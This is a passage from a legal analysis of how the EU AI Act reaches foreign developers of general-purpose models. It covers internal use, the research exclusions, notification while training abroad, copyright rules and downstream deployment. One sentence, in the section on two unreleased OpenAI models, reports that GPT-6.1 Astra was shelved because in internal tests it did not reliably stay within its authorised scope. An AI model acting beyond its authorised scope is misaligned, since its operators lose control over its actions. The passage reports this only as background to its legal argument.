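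Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the efficiency of the company's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on. Pistillo argues that a model in a system like this is covered once the developer puts the system into service, even without a public release. Under this argument, a model that the developer had not yet built into any system would not be covered.

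Pistillo adds that, under the opposite interpretation, the Act would oddly cover an internal system built on a narrow and fairly weak model but not the most capable general-purpose models used in the same office. This would be hard to reconcile with a recital under which systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

The exemption for internal processes gives him some further support. If internal use could never place a model on the market, the drafters would have had little reason to exempt some internal use. A developer could answer that the drafters may only have wanted to reassure companies, since the exemption contains the words "in any case", which lawyers often use for a point they think is already true.

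The argument is plausible for a developer that gives its newest model to engineers in Dublin, but not for one whose engineers, computers and customers are all outside the EU. The recital applies only if the developer has put the system into service, and Article 3(11) counts a developer's own use only if it is "in the Union". Building a system in Texas for use there does not meet that definition, however powerful the model is.

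### What a recital can and cannot do

Recitals explain why the legislature adopted a law, and courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but they do not create duties. In *Casa Fleischhandels*, Case C-215/88, the Court of Justice said that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. Pistillo cites this case to support using recital 97 to interpret Article 3.

Other judgments he cites limit how recitals can be used. In *Nilsson* (Case C-162/97, 1998), the Court held that the preamble to a law has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (Case C-136/04, 2005), it added that a recital cannot justify interpreting a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording. Pistillo lists five later judgments on the point, from 2014 to 2025.

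Pistillo uses these judgments to argue that recital 109 cannot widen the Act's research exclusion. The recital seems to excuse anyone who uses a model for scientific research, but the exclusion itself, in Article 2(6), also requires the developer to have made the model specifically for that purpose. By the same reasoning, recital 97 cannot widen the Act's definition of placing on the market.

The recital can still help a court choose between possible meanings of that definition. A judge could find the word "supply" broad enough to include giving an internal assistant to employees in Dublin, and use the recital to confirm that reading. Another judge could find that supply requires a recipient outside the company, in which case the recital could not help. The Court of Justice has not ruled on which reading is correct.

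A court has no such choice about the words "on the Union market", which appear in both Article 3(9) and Article 3(10). It would have to ignore them to apply the Act to a model with no connection to the EU, or to adopt the broad reading of the sentence on systemic-risk models. Article 55 places the additional duties on providers of such models. A company becomes a provider only by placing its model on the market, and the word "always" in a recital cannot remove that requirement.

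### Narrower readings of the Act

The strongest textual objection to covering internal use comes from Article 2(1)(a), which refers to both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only to placing on the market for general-purpose models. Pistillo finds this objection unpersuasive because he thinks recital 97 makes up for the missing phrase, and he speculates that the legislature may have seen no need to include it. A stricter reader would say that a recital cannot add a trigger that the article leaves out.

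He also considers whether the legislature might have wanted this result. He cites a 2024 commentary in which Van Eecke and Regenhardt suggest that the obligations for general-purpose models could be seen as a "light" version of those for AI systems. If so, it is less odd that putting a system into service triggers duties while putting a model into service does not.

The debate over Claude Mythos Preview also supports a narrower reading of the Act, although it did not concern purely internal use. Laura Caroli's account implies that Anthropic did not place the model on the EU market by sharing it with dozens of outside organisations. If so, use by a developer's own staff seems even less likely to count as placing a model on the market.

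The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, as saying that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose models have more than one reasonable interpretation. That seems right for internal use in a European office. The narrower reading fits the articles better, but the recital and the Commission's guidelines support the broader reading enough that a developer should not count on winning.

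### Two unreleased OpenAI models

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Unlike the company in the opening example, OpenAI has staff and customers in the EU. But planning to release a model does not supply it to anyone, so the shelved launch did not make OpenAI the model's provider.

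The Commission may be able to avoid recital 97 in this case. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, and the name GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, but does not prove, that the two models share an origin. If GPT-6 Astra is on the EU market and OpenAI trained it further to make GPT-6.1 Astra, the Commission could regard the shelved version as a later stage in the lifecycle of a model that already has a provider. OpenAI's continuing duties as a provider would then extend to the unreleased version.

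If GPT-6.1 Astra came from a separate pre-training run, whether the Act covers it would depend on how OpenAI uses it. Safety testing before a release probably falls within the Act's separate exclusion for pre-market testing. If engineers in an EU office use the model for everyday programming, Pistillo's argument about internal systems applies. The Commission would have a better case if OpenAI used the model to run part of ChatGPT for European customers, because the internal process could be essential to a service that people in the EU receive.

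In the other case, OpenAI has published a model's work without releasing the model. Its October 2026 announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, accompanied the release of 722 mathematical manuscripts that came from the model. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A mathematician in Warsaw can read the manuscripts and use the results but cannot put a question to the model, so OpenAI has supplied the papers in the EU but not the model.

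The Commission could try to apply its example of internal processes here too. The model was presumably essential to producing the manuscripts, OpenAI gave them to third parties, and free supply can still be commercial if it helps to attract customers. But on that reading, a developer would place a model on the EU market whenever it published something the model wrote. Article 2(1)(c) is where the legislature dealt with output, and it covers only AI systems. Treating a published proof as supply of the model would extend that clause to models, and nothing in the articles supports doing so.

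The mathematical model may well be a systemic-risk model. If so, under the Commission's FAQ, OpenAI could not use the exemption for purely internal processes. OpenAI would need that exemption only if it had otherwise placed the model on the market, for instance by putting a system built on it into service in a European office. If its researchers used the model only in the United States, OpenAI did not place it on the market. If colleagues in Europe also used it, OpenAI would have to rely on the narrower reading of the Act or on the exclusion for scientific research.

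To apply any of these arguments, the Commission would need to know where OpenAI's staff used each model and for what purpose. It can demand information from a model's provider, but OpenAI could reply that it is not the provider of a model it has never placed on the market.

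## Which research and pre-market work does the EU Act exclude?

Three provisions of the AI Act exclude research or early work on a model. Article 2(6) covers models and systems that exist only for scientific research. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model or system enters the market. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. These exclusions matter to a foreign developer that has staff in Europe, tests a model with a European partner or publishes a model's weights. A developer with no link to the EU does not need them, because the Act does not apply to it.

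| Provision | What it excludes | When the exclusion ends | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Models and systems, and their output, if scientific research is the sole purpose of both development and use | When the model or system acquires another purpose | Any developer, public or private, that meets the test |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development activity on a model or system, except testing in real-world conditions | When the developer places it on the market or puts it into service | Anyone doing the work, including for profit |
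| Article 3(63) | General-purpose models in use for research, development or prototyping | When the developer places the model on the market | The model's developer |

The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces Article 2(6), and SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions* reproduces Article 3(63). Both texts date from 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act, so a developer should check the consolidated version before relying on an exclusion.

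### Research with a model and research on a model

Pistillo separates the two exclusions in Article 2 by distinguishing research on a model from research that uses one. Article 2(8) concerns work on a model before anyone puts it into service, such as measuring whether a new chatbot gives dangerous answers. It does not cover the use of a model to produce research, as when a team trains a model to simulate proteins and then uses it in experiments. For that, a developer needs Article 2(6), which can continue to apply after the model enters service.

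Pistillo reads the words "specifically" and "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) as requiring that scientific research be the only reason for both training and using the model. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps any other AI system used for research within the Act. A company therefore cannot exclude its commercial chatbot by showing that some of its staff use it for scientific research.

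Recital 109 is broader than the article, since it exempts people who develop "or" use models for scientific research. The recital cannot widen the article, but the conflict matters less than it might seem, because a biologist who only uses another company's model is not its provider and so has no provider's duties.

A general model is harder to classify when it is part of a system built only for research, such as a tool for analysing telescope images. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that one might qualify for the exclusion without the other. The Act could then exclude the tool but still cover the general model inside it.

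Article 2(8) is broader because it covers "any" research, testing or development activity. Pistillo leaves open whether this includes every stage from planning and pre-training to fine-tuning. Apollo Research, in its summary of his memorandum, treats all those stages as outside the Act, a reading that fits the word "any" better.

A footnote in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) describes it as somewhat puzzling that Article 3(63) excludes pre-market research when Article 2(8) already does. The repetition has two possible effects. First, a model outside the definition of a general-purpose model cannot be a systemic-risk model either, however much computing power its training took. Second, the exclusion in Article 3(63) ends only when the developer places the model on the market, while Article 2(8) stops applying as soon as the developer puts it into service. A developer that gives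 an internal system to its engineers in Dublin could therefore lose the protection of Article 2(8) but still argue under Article 3(63) that the model inside was only a prototype.

Recital 97 makes that argument harder to sustain. It describes the exclusion as covering only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, a restriction that is not in Article 3(63). The developer would also have to overcome the recital's sentence about models built into a provider's own systems.

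The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* omits these differences. It describes the exemption as covering research, development and prototyping that take place before a system or model is released on the market, and does not mention putting a system into service. A developer that relied on this summary could miss that Article 2(8)'s protection can end earlier, when a system is put into service.

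### Testing by partners and in real-world conditions

Article 2(8) does not specify who must do the testing, so it can cover a laboratory in Paris that examines an unreleased model for its foreign developer. But the exclusion applies only until the developer places the model on the market, so it does not settle whether giving the laboratory access was already a supply. To show that it was not, the developer would have to argue that the laboratory only examined the model and reported back, without using it in its own business.

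The law firm CMS suggested that Anthropic could probably rely on this exclusion for Claude Mythos Preview. The argument is convincing for access given to evaluators, but much less so for a partner that uses the model to find weaknesses in its own software. Such a partner is using the model for its intended purpose, even if it also sends Anthropic comments.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* gives the example of a hospital system that runs in "silent mode", collecting live data without displaying its results. This may still be a test of the system for its intended purpose. A foreign company that ran such a trial in Lyon could face the rules for AI systems before it had sold anything. The research exclusion in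 Article 3(63) has no exception for real-world testing, so the trial alone would not bring the underlying model within the definition of a general-purpose model.

### Publishing a research model

Article 2(6) refers to models put into service for research, but does not mention placing them on the market. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, conclude that the article protects research inside an institution and the direct supply of a model to a collaborator, but not publication. AI researchers routinely upload models with their papers, and could lose the exclusion by doing so. In 2023, before the Act was final, Hacker and colleagues, whom Pistillo quotes, similarly thought that a public release was unlikely to have research as its sole purpose.

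The opposing argument is that publication is part of science. Wernick and Meding acknowledge that leading conferences encourage authors to publish their models and code. They respond that a dictionary defines research as systematic investigation, and a researcher can complete that without uploading anything. A dictionary definition is weak support for restricting science, particularly as recital 25 requires the Act to respect scientific freedom. Their better argument is that the legislature did not include placing on the market in Article 2(6).

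Uploading weights to a global repository can place a model on the EU market, so universities far from Europe can be affected. A university in Boston that lost the research exclusion could still argue that its upload was not a commercial activity.

Researchers might also have to follow the Act to publish their work. According to Wernick and Meding, the research ethics rules of the International Conference on Machine Learning require compliance with the Act. A conference can set this condition for authors anywhere, but that does not extend the Act's legal scope.

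### Scientific and product-oriented research

The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo infers that research counts as scientific only if it is not product-oriented. The distinction has little practical effect until the developer places the resulting system or model on the market or puts it into service, because Article 2(8) excludes both kinds of research before then. Afterwards, only a model devoted to scientific research can remain excluded.

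Recital 159 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives scientific research a broader meaning that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Pistillo notes that the legal scholar Michèle Finck has drawn parallels between the GDPR and the AI Act. If the same meaning applied to the AI Act, much of the work in a company's laboratory could count as scientific research.

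There are reasons to doubt that the GDPR's broad definition of scientific research applies to the AI Act. Recital 25 of the AI Act contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, which the GDPR recital does not do. Research status also relaxes only some of the GDPR's rules, while Article 2(6) exempts qualifying systems and models from the whole AI Act, so a broad definition would have much larger effects there.

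Several scholars think the boundary is hard to apply. Wernick and Meding cite Finck's view that the exclusion is precarious in practice, and Colonna's that it is difficult to foresee when research with a private partner will turn into product development. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI research* points out that public funders may require researchers to share results with industry or even partner with a company, so a project can have a commercial side that the scientists did not choose.

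The developer's legal form does not settle whether the exclusions apply. Wernick and Meding regard the research units of companies such as Google and Meta as borderline. They cite De Vries, who accepted in 2021 that work by a unit such as Google Health could sometimes be scientific. They also recognise that reading the exclusions too broadly would weaken companies' duties.

### The comparison with chemicals law

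Pistillo looks for a clearer test in REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. REACH defines scientific research as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance per year. It defines product-oriented research as scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency counts laboratory diagnostics as scientific research and pilot-plant trials of a production process as product-oriented.

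Pistillo derives two tests from these definitions, scale and purpose. By these tests, AI research would be scientific if it took place at laboratory scale under controlled conditions and did not aim to improve a product. He suggests that controlled conditions may justify lighter regulation because they limit the harm from accidents.

One of his examples is the "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, so they can study it. Another is a model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. By contrast, he treats work on making AI chips run more efficiently as product-oriented.

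Pistillo himself doubts that scale can distinguish scientific research from product development. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous project, and the ATLAS paper announcing the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors, but the work was science rather than product development. A developer might one day train a very large model purely for science too. The GDPR's description of research does not mention scale.

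Without a test of scale, the research exclusion depends entirely on the work's purpose, which can be unclear. For example, researchers doing basic science may discover a new way for models to learn, and their employer may then use it to train its next commercial model.

The comparison has further weaknesses. REACH defines both categories and sets a limit in tonnes, but the AI Act does neither. The Act uses training compute, an obvious substitute for tonnage, to classify models, not to separate science from product development. REACH also describes product-oriented research as "scientific development", so the two categories are not opposites there. The analogy helps with easy cases such as the fruit fly, but no court has to adopt it, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on what "scientific research" means in the AI Act.

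### Three examples

#### A model built to study interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to understand the calculations behind a model's answers. Pistillo describes models that OpenAI trained with an architecture similar to that of the old GPT-2, forcing most of their weights to zero to make the calculations easier to follow. If a foreign developer's team in Dublin trained a model like this and used it only for interpretability research, Article 2(6) would very probably exclude it.

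On Wernick and Meding's reading, publishing the weights might end that exclusion. The developer would probably still have no duties for the model, because training a model the size of GPT-2 takes far fewer than the 10^23 operations the Commission uses as a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models.

The answer changes if the team studies the company's newest commercial model instead, because the company did not build that model specifically for science, though the scientific question may be identical. The team could rely on Article 2(8) until the company placed the model on the market or put it into service.

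#### A model that automates its developer's AI research

Pistillo cites OpenAI's goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026. Suppose another developer gives its engineers in Dublin an unreleased model that designs experiments and writes training code for its successor.

Article 2(6) probably does not cover this model. If the developer also plans to sell the model, it did not build it solely for research. Even a model built only for this job would help produce the company's next product. The developer could reply that the model sometimes discovers general scientific methods, but it would have to show that making such discoveries was the model's only purpose.

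The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers the work on the successor, but not the use of the research model once it is in service. The developer's best argument comes from Article 3(63), because the unreleased model is being used for research and development, and the definition does not require the research to be about the model. The Commission could answer that the developer has put a system built on the model into service in Dublin, so under recital 97 the model is already on the market. The result would then depend on the wider dispute about internal use.

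If all the engineers and computers were in Texas, the Commission could not give that answer.

#### A prototype that becomes a product

If a developer outside the EU trains a prototype in January, tests it until the autumn and sells access to its first EU customer in October, the Act does not impose a provider's duties on the work before October. Under recital 25, this exclusion does not excuse the developer from complying once the research leads to a product on the market.

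Some duties that begin in October concern earlier events. The technical documentation must describe how the developer trained the model, and the public summary must cover the training content. A developer that kept no records in January may be unable to produce either in October. Wernick and Meding, citing Colonna, note that, in practice, companies must start planning for compliance during research and development.

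*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI research* discusses whether a model developed only for research that later turns out to have commercial value would lose its exclusion retroactively or could never be used outside research. The wording of Article 2(6) requires neither result. The exclusion ends when the model's use is no longer solely scientific, but the earlier research does not become a breach, and the developer may sell the model if it meets the duties that then apply.

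A developer that intended to sell the model from the start could never have relied on Article 2(6). This would matter only if it had put the model into service in the EU before selling it, because Article 2(8) would have protected the work until then anyway.

### Why Article 2(1) comes first

Article 2(1) determines whom the Act covers. The exclusions only remove models or activities that the Act would otherwise cover, so a model that doesn't qualify for an exclusion is not automatically covered. The Texas model that automates its developer's research is probably not "scientific" under Article 2(6), but the developer still has no duties under the Act because it has not placed the model on the EU market.

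According to a caption in Apollo Research's summary, internal deployment triggers the Act unless the model or system is solely for scientific research. Taken alone, that would cover a model used only in Texas. The summary's arguments are narrower, and each depends on a link to the EU, such as staff based there or output used there.

*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* lists offshore deployment among hypothetical ways to circumvent the Act. That concern makes sense when a hospital in the EU uses the output of an AI system located abroad, but not for a general-purpose model, because the Act's output clause does not cover such models.

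A model can be on sale in Brazil for years and still be "prior to" market entry under Article 2(8), because only the Union market counts. The exclusion would not cover the Brazilian sales, which are not research or testing, but the developer does not need it to while it has no link to the EU. If it later gives engineers in Dublin access to the model, it can no longer rely on that and may then need one of the exclusions.

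## Does the EU Act impose duties while a model is being trained abroad?

A developer that never intends to enter the EU market very probably has no duties under the Act while it trains a model abroad. A developer that does plan to enter may have to notify the Commission during training that the model will be a systemic-risk model. Its other duties generally fall due at market entry, but it may be unable to meet them then unless it has kept records and respected copyright reservations from the start.

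### Lifecycle and market entry

The Act's duties fall on providers, and a developer becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. But the European Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with the start of the large pre-training run, and it expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks throughout that lifecycle. The Commission relies on recitals 114 and 115, which refer to measures along the entire lifecycle, including cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which is a data centre in Texas if the model is trained there.

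Most of the apparent contradiction disappears because market entry determines whether a developer is a provider, while the lifecycle determines how much of the model's history a provider's duties cover. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model because developers constantly fine-tune, compress and merge their models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

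In a part of its guidelines that is harder to reconcile with the Act, the Commission states that the provider of a systemic-risk model must comply as soon as the model meets the condition for that class. A training run of 2 × 10^26 operations passes the EU threshold of 10^25 after 5% of the planned computing. If the guidelines are taken literally, the duties to evaluate the model and secure the data centre would begin then, perhaps a year before launch.

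A developer has good arguments against that reading. Article 2(8) excludes development work before market entry from the Act, and under recital 97 the duties for models apply once the model is on the market. A more natural reading is that the provider must have an adequate risk assessment ready when the model launches, including whatever the provider needed to learn during training. No court has decided whether the Commission could fine a provider, after launch, for failing to assess risks while the model was in training.

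### How notification works

Article 52(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires "the relevant provider" to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition for systemic risk or "it becomes known that it will be met".

The second possibility can move the deadline to before training starts. According to Recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers reserve computing power in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The European Commission concludes that providers should estimate total compute before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations.

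If the estimate is lower, the provider must track its actual and expected computing for the rest of the model's lifecycle. Suppose it plans 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^24, so it does not need to notify. If it later decides to use 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning instead, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25, and the two weeks start when it knows this, even if the extra training has not begun.

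The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act* states that a provider that can foresee passing the threshold must notify before training the model. The Commission, however, asks only for the estimate before the run and allows up to two weeks for the notice, so a provider that finished its estimate the day before training could notify after the run had started.

The notification should give the estimated amount of computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and explain how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. A provider that argues that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class must add evidence of the model's actual or expected capabilities, such as forecast benchmark results. The extra duties continue to apply unless the Commission accepts the argument, in which case they end when the provider learns of the decision.

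*Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* shows that the European Commission may designate a systemic-risk model it discovers, even if the provider did not report the model. The Commission says it may also fine the provider for failing to notify it, and that the provider's duties then apply from the date the model met the condition for classification, not the date of designation.

### Developers that plan to stay out of the EU

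Article 52 does not specify whether a developer can be the "relevant provider" before it has placed anything on the market. The definition in Article 3(3) rules this out. Article 3(63) supports this conclusion, because it does not count a model in development before market entry as a general-purpose AI model. On this strict reading, no developer would have to notify the Commission while training a new model.

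Recital 112's explanation of why providers can notify before training ends would then matter only for models already on the market that their providers were training further. To give early notification a real purpose, a court would have to read "provider" in Article 52 as including a developer that intends to place the model on the EU market.

The European Commission reads the Act as imposing duties during training if a company intends to place the model on the EU market. Its guidelines tell companies that were training systemic-risk models in August 2025 "with a view to placing" them on the market to notify within two weeks. Its questions and answers on the EU's code of practice likewise describe the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market".

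Even this broader reading excludes a developer that does not intend to enter the EU market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, states that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Such a developer can therefore train a model of any size abroad without notifying the Commission, although the Court of Justice has not interpreted "relevant provider".

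Intention can be hard to prove. A company that already sells models in the EU is the provider of those models, but the word "relevant" suggests that Article 52 applies to the specific model in question. Past launches are still evidence, since a company that has released every earlier model in Europe will struggle to deny that it planned to release the next one there. A plan to launch "worldwide" includes the EU unless the company intends to block access there.

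An undecided developer could notify the Commission as a precaution. Notifying takes little work and would not involve supplying the model to anyone, but the Commission could later cite the notice as evidence that the developer intended to enter the market.

### Three launch plans

Suppose that in February 2027, three companies outside the EU each plan a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations that will last from March to June. They differ only in their plans for Europe.

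| Time | Launch planned from the start | Launch decided after training | Launch planned, then abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Estimate computing and notify | No duty | Estimate computing and notify |
| March to June | Keep records and assess risks for the launch | No duty | Keep records and assess risks for the launch |
| August | Finish the assessment and appoint a representative | Decide to launch, notify and start preparing | Abandon the launch |
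| October | Launch and comply as a provider | Launch and comply as a provider | No provider's duties for this model |

The company that decides late to enter the EU knew in February that its model would pass the threshold. On a literal reading of Article 52, its notice is already months overdue when it becomes a provider, but it could not have broken a duty that did not yet apply to it. For companies that were training models in August 2025, the Commission counted the two weeks from the date the duty began to apply, even though some of them must have known about their computing needs much earlier. This supports a more sensible reading. By analogy, the company should notify within two weeks of deciding to enter the EU. If it decides less than two weeks before launch, it would be safer to notify before the launch.

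If the company that abandons its launch never notified the Commission, then on the Commission's reading it may have broken Article 52 in February, when it still planned to sell in Europe. But to fine the company, the Commission would have to treat it as the model's provider even though it never placed the model on the market, which is very difficult under Article 3(3). If the company did notify, it would be sensible to tell the Commission that the plan has changed. The guidelines explain how to contest a model's classification but not how to withdraw a notification.

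A company could also abandon one version of a model and launch another. If both come from the same large pre-training run, the Commission regards them as one model, so the notification for that model would still be relevant even if the company never released the version it first intended to sell.

### Records of training already done

The technical documentation and the public summary of training content must also cover work the developer did abroad before it had any duties. These disclosure requirements do not oblige the developer to have trained the model in a particular way.

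The European Commission does not require providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 to retrain them to correct past actions if this is impossible, or if information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. Providers must disclose and justify any such case in the copyright policy and the summary.

The concession does not cover a model first placed on the EU market in 2027, even if its developer trained it only for domestic customers.

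### Copyright rules for training abroad

The copyright policy raises a harder problem because it may affect whether the developer was free to train on the data. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect reservations of rights under the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

That directive allows text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works to find patterns, if the person doing it has lawful access. Copyright owners can opt out by reserving their rights, for example through machine-readable instructions on a website. They cannot opt out of a separate exception for research organisations.

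Under *Recital 106*, any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU through lower copyright standards elsewhere. The law firm Freshfields describes the worry as forum shopping, where a developer trains in a country with few restrictions and then sells the model everywhere. Freshfields thinks the EU's legislators had this in mind during their final negotiations on the Act.

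#### The case against recital 106

João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025) that the recital goes too far. He uses an example from another scholar, Alexander Peukert, in which a company does all its copying and training in Japan, where the rules on data mining are looser, and then offers the model in the EU. A European copyright owner sues because the company ignored an opt-out. An EU court might not be able to hear the case. If it did, it would apply Japanese copyright law to the copying and would probably find no infringement.

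Quintais argues that offering the model in the EU later does not change this, because copying works and supplying a model are legally separate acts. Article 53(1)(c) requires compliance only with EU copyright law, which does not govern the copying in Japan. He concludes that a non-binding recital cannot extend EU copyright law to that copying, and that penalising a company that had complied with the applicable law would be unreasonable. Meta and Google, which both have a commercial interest in the answer, funded the research project through the Lisbon Council, the think tank that published the paper. Quintais states that he worked independently.

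The law firm Bristows makes a similar objection in *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules*, noting that Article 53(1)(c) does not mention copying outside the EU. It also doubts that the duty would achieve much, because an organisation such as LAION, which compiles datasets that others use for training, does the copying but is not the provider of a model.

#### Replies to the criticism

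The best reply is that the copyright policy is a condition for entering the market. Quintais attributes this view to Giuseppe Abbamonte, who derives it from Article 2(1)(a). On this view, the EU is setting the terms on which a model made in Japan can be sold in the EU, as it does for other products, rather than regulating copying in Japan.

Eleonora Rosati's *Infringing AI* connects the copying more closely to the sale, describing text and data mining as a step in developing and offering AI models, not an end in itself. Quintais takes the argument to be that EU law can apply because the copying is an essential part of a process that ends in the EU. He rejects it, arguing that the Act and copyright law both distinguish training a model from supplying it.

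He also considers a compromise, discussed by Peukert, under which the duty would cover foreign training only if the developer collected material from servers in the EU. This rule would be hard to apply because a developer may not know which server its software copied from. Websites often store copies on servers in many countries to make pages load faster. In *Wintersteiger*, a 2012 case about jurisdiction, the Court of Justice refused to rely on a server's location when it was uncertain.

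Abbamonte's argument is stronger than Quintais allows. The phrase "a policy to comply with Union law" could mean following EU copyright law where it already applies, or following its standards as a condition of selling a model in the EU. A court can use Recital 106 to help choose between these meanings. The recital keeps the territorial link because it addresses only providers that place models on the EU market. Quintais's objection still has force, because if the legislature had wanted to attach such an unusual condition to foreign copying, it could have put it in the article. Quintais cites no judgment that settles the point.

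On either view, breaching the policy duty is not itself copyright infringement. The Commission could fine the provider, but the copyright owner could not use the AI Act to claim damages for copying in Japan.

#### Timing the copyright policy

The Commission expects providers to apply the copyright policy throughout the model's lifecycle, which it treats as starting with the large pre-training run. But developers usually collect much of their data before that run. Recital 106 avoids this gap by referring to the acts "underpinning the training", a phrase that naturally covers earlier copying.

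A company that plans an EU launch from the start can respect opt-outs when it collects the data, but one that decides to enter after training cannot go back and do so. If the Commission insists on EU standards for the copying, the late entrant may have to retrain the model, defend Quintais's interpretation or stay out of the EU. A developer that never enters the EU market does not need an EU copyright policy.

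### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the most detailed expectations for the training period. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the Code is not legally binding, so its commitments apply only to companies that sign it.

A signatory must adopt a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework must include estimates of when the company will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than its existing ones. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission under Article 52, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. A company that notifies on 15 February 2027 would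 have until 15 March to approve its framework, even if it planned to launch in October.

During development, the signatory must run lighter evaluations at points it chose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. It must protect the model against theft and unauthorised access until it deletes the weights or makes them publicly available, unless the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. It must complete a full risk assessment before launch and give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of launch. If the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim report first and delay the full one by up to 15 business days.

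The most demanding commitment is that signatories will continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. That could require a company to pause a training run in Texas before anyone in the EU has used the model. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them in its framework.

It is less clear whether a signatory has promised to do this for a model it will never offer in the EU. It probably has not, because the chapter is addressed to providers of systemic-risk models and adopts the Act's definitions, although the framework must take account of models the company is developing or using as well as those on the market. Some signatories may still apply the same process to every model, because running separate safety procedures would be inconvenient.

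Quinn Emanuel lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta said it would not sign. A provider that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office how it does so. The European Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with the Code, and warns that providers that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

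## What happens when someone else brings a foreign model into the EU?

A developer can become a provider under the AI Act because of what its customer does. In the Commission's view, if a company abroad builds the model into a product and launches it in the EU, the model enters the EU market too. The original developer then has a provider's duties, unless it had clearly ruled out the EU, in which case the company that brought the model in has them. The Act gives reasonable support for holding the original developer responsible, but transferring the duties to the other company is much harder to reconcile with the Act's definition of a provider. The Court of Justice has not ruled on either point.

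### From the developer to the product

Suppose a developer in Texas supplies a model to a software company in São Paulo, which builds it into an accounting assistant. The developer has no customers in the EU. To find the model's provider, paragraphs 57 to 59 of the European Commission's guidelines ask up to three questions in order:

1. Did the developer first supply the model to the downstream company on the EU market? If so, the developer is the provider of the model, and the downstream company may be the provider of the AI system built on it.
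2. If not, did the downstream company place its system on the EU market or put it into service there? If it did neither, the model has not entered the EU by this route.
3. If it did, had the developer excluded the distribution and use of the model on the EU market in a "clear and unequivocal way", including its use in systems meant for the EU?

| First supply to the downstream company | Does its system enter the EU? | Had the developer excluded the EU? | Provider of the model |
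|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | Not relevant | Not relevant | The developer |
| Outside the EU market | No | Not relevant | Nobody |
| Outside the EU market | Yes | No | The developer |
| Outside the EU market | Yes | Yes | The downstream company |

Freshfields simplifies the first question to whether the downstream company is in the EU. The Commission's wording refers to the Union market, so the answer is open to dispute when a company has offices both inside and outside the EU.

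The São Paulo company could bring the model into the EU without selling anything there, perhaps without the Texas developer ever knowing. Giving the assistant to bookkeepers in a Lisbon branch would be enough, because a company's own use of a system in the Union counts as putting it into service.

The developer must appoint its EU representative before the system enters the EU. A developer that did not know of its customer's plans would miss that deadline, and paragraphs 57 to 59 contain no grace period for it.

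If a developer let even one partner launch its model in the EU, that launch would place the model on the market and the developer would be its provider, even if it had excluded most other customers.

### Does the Act's definition support the Commission?

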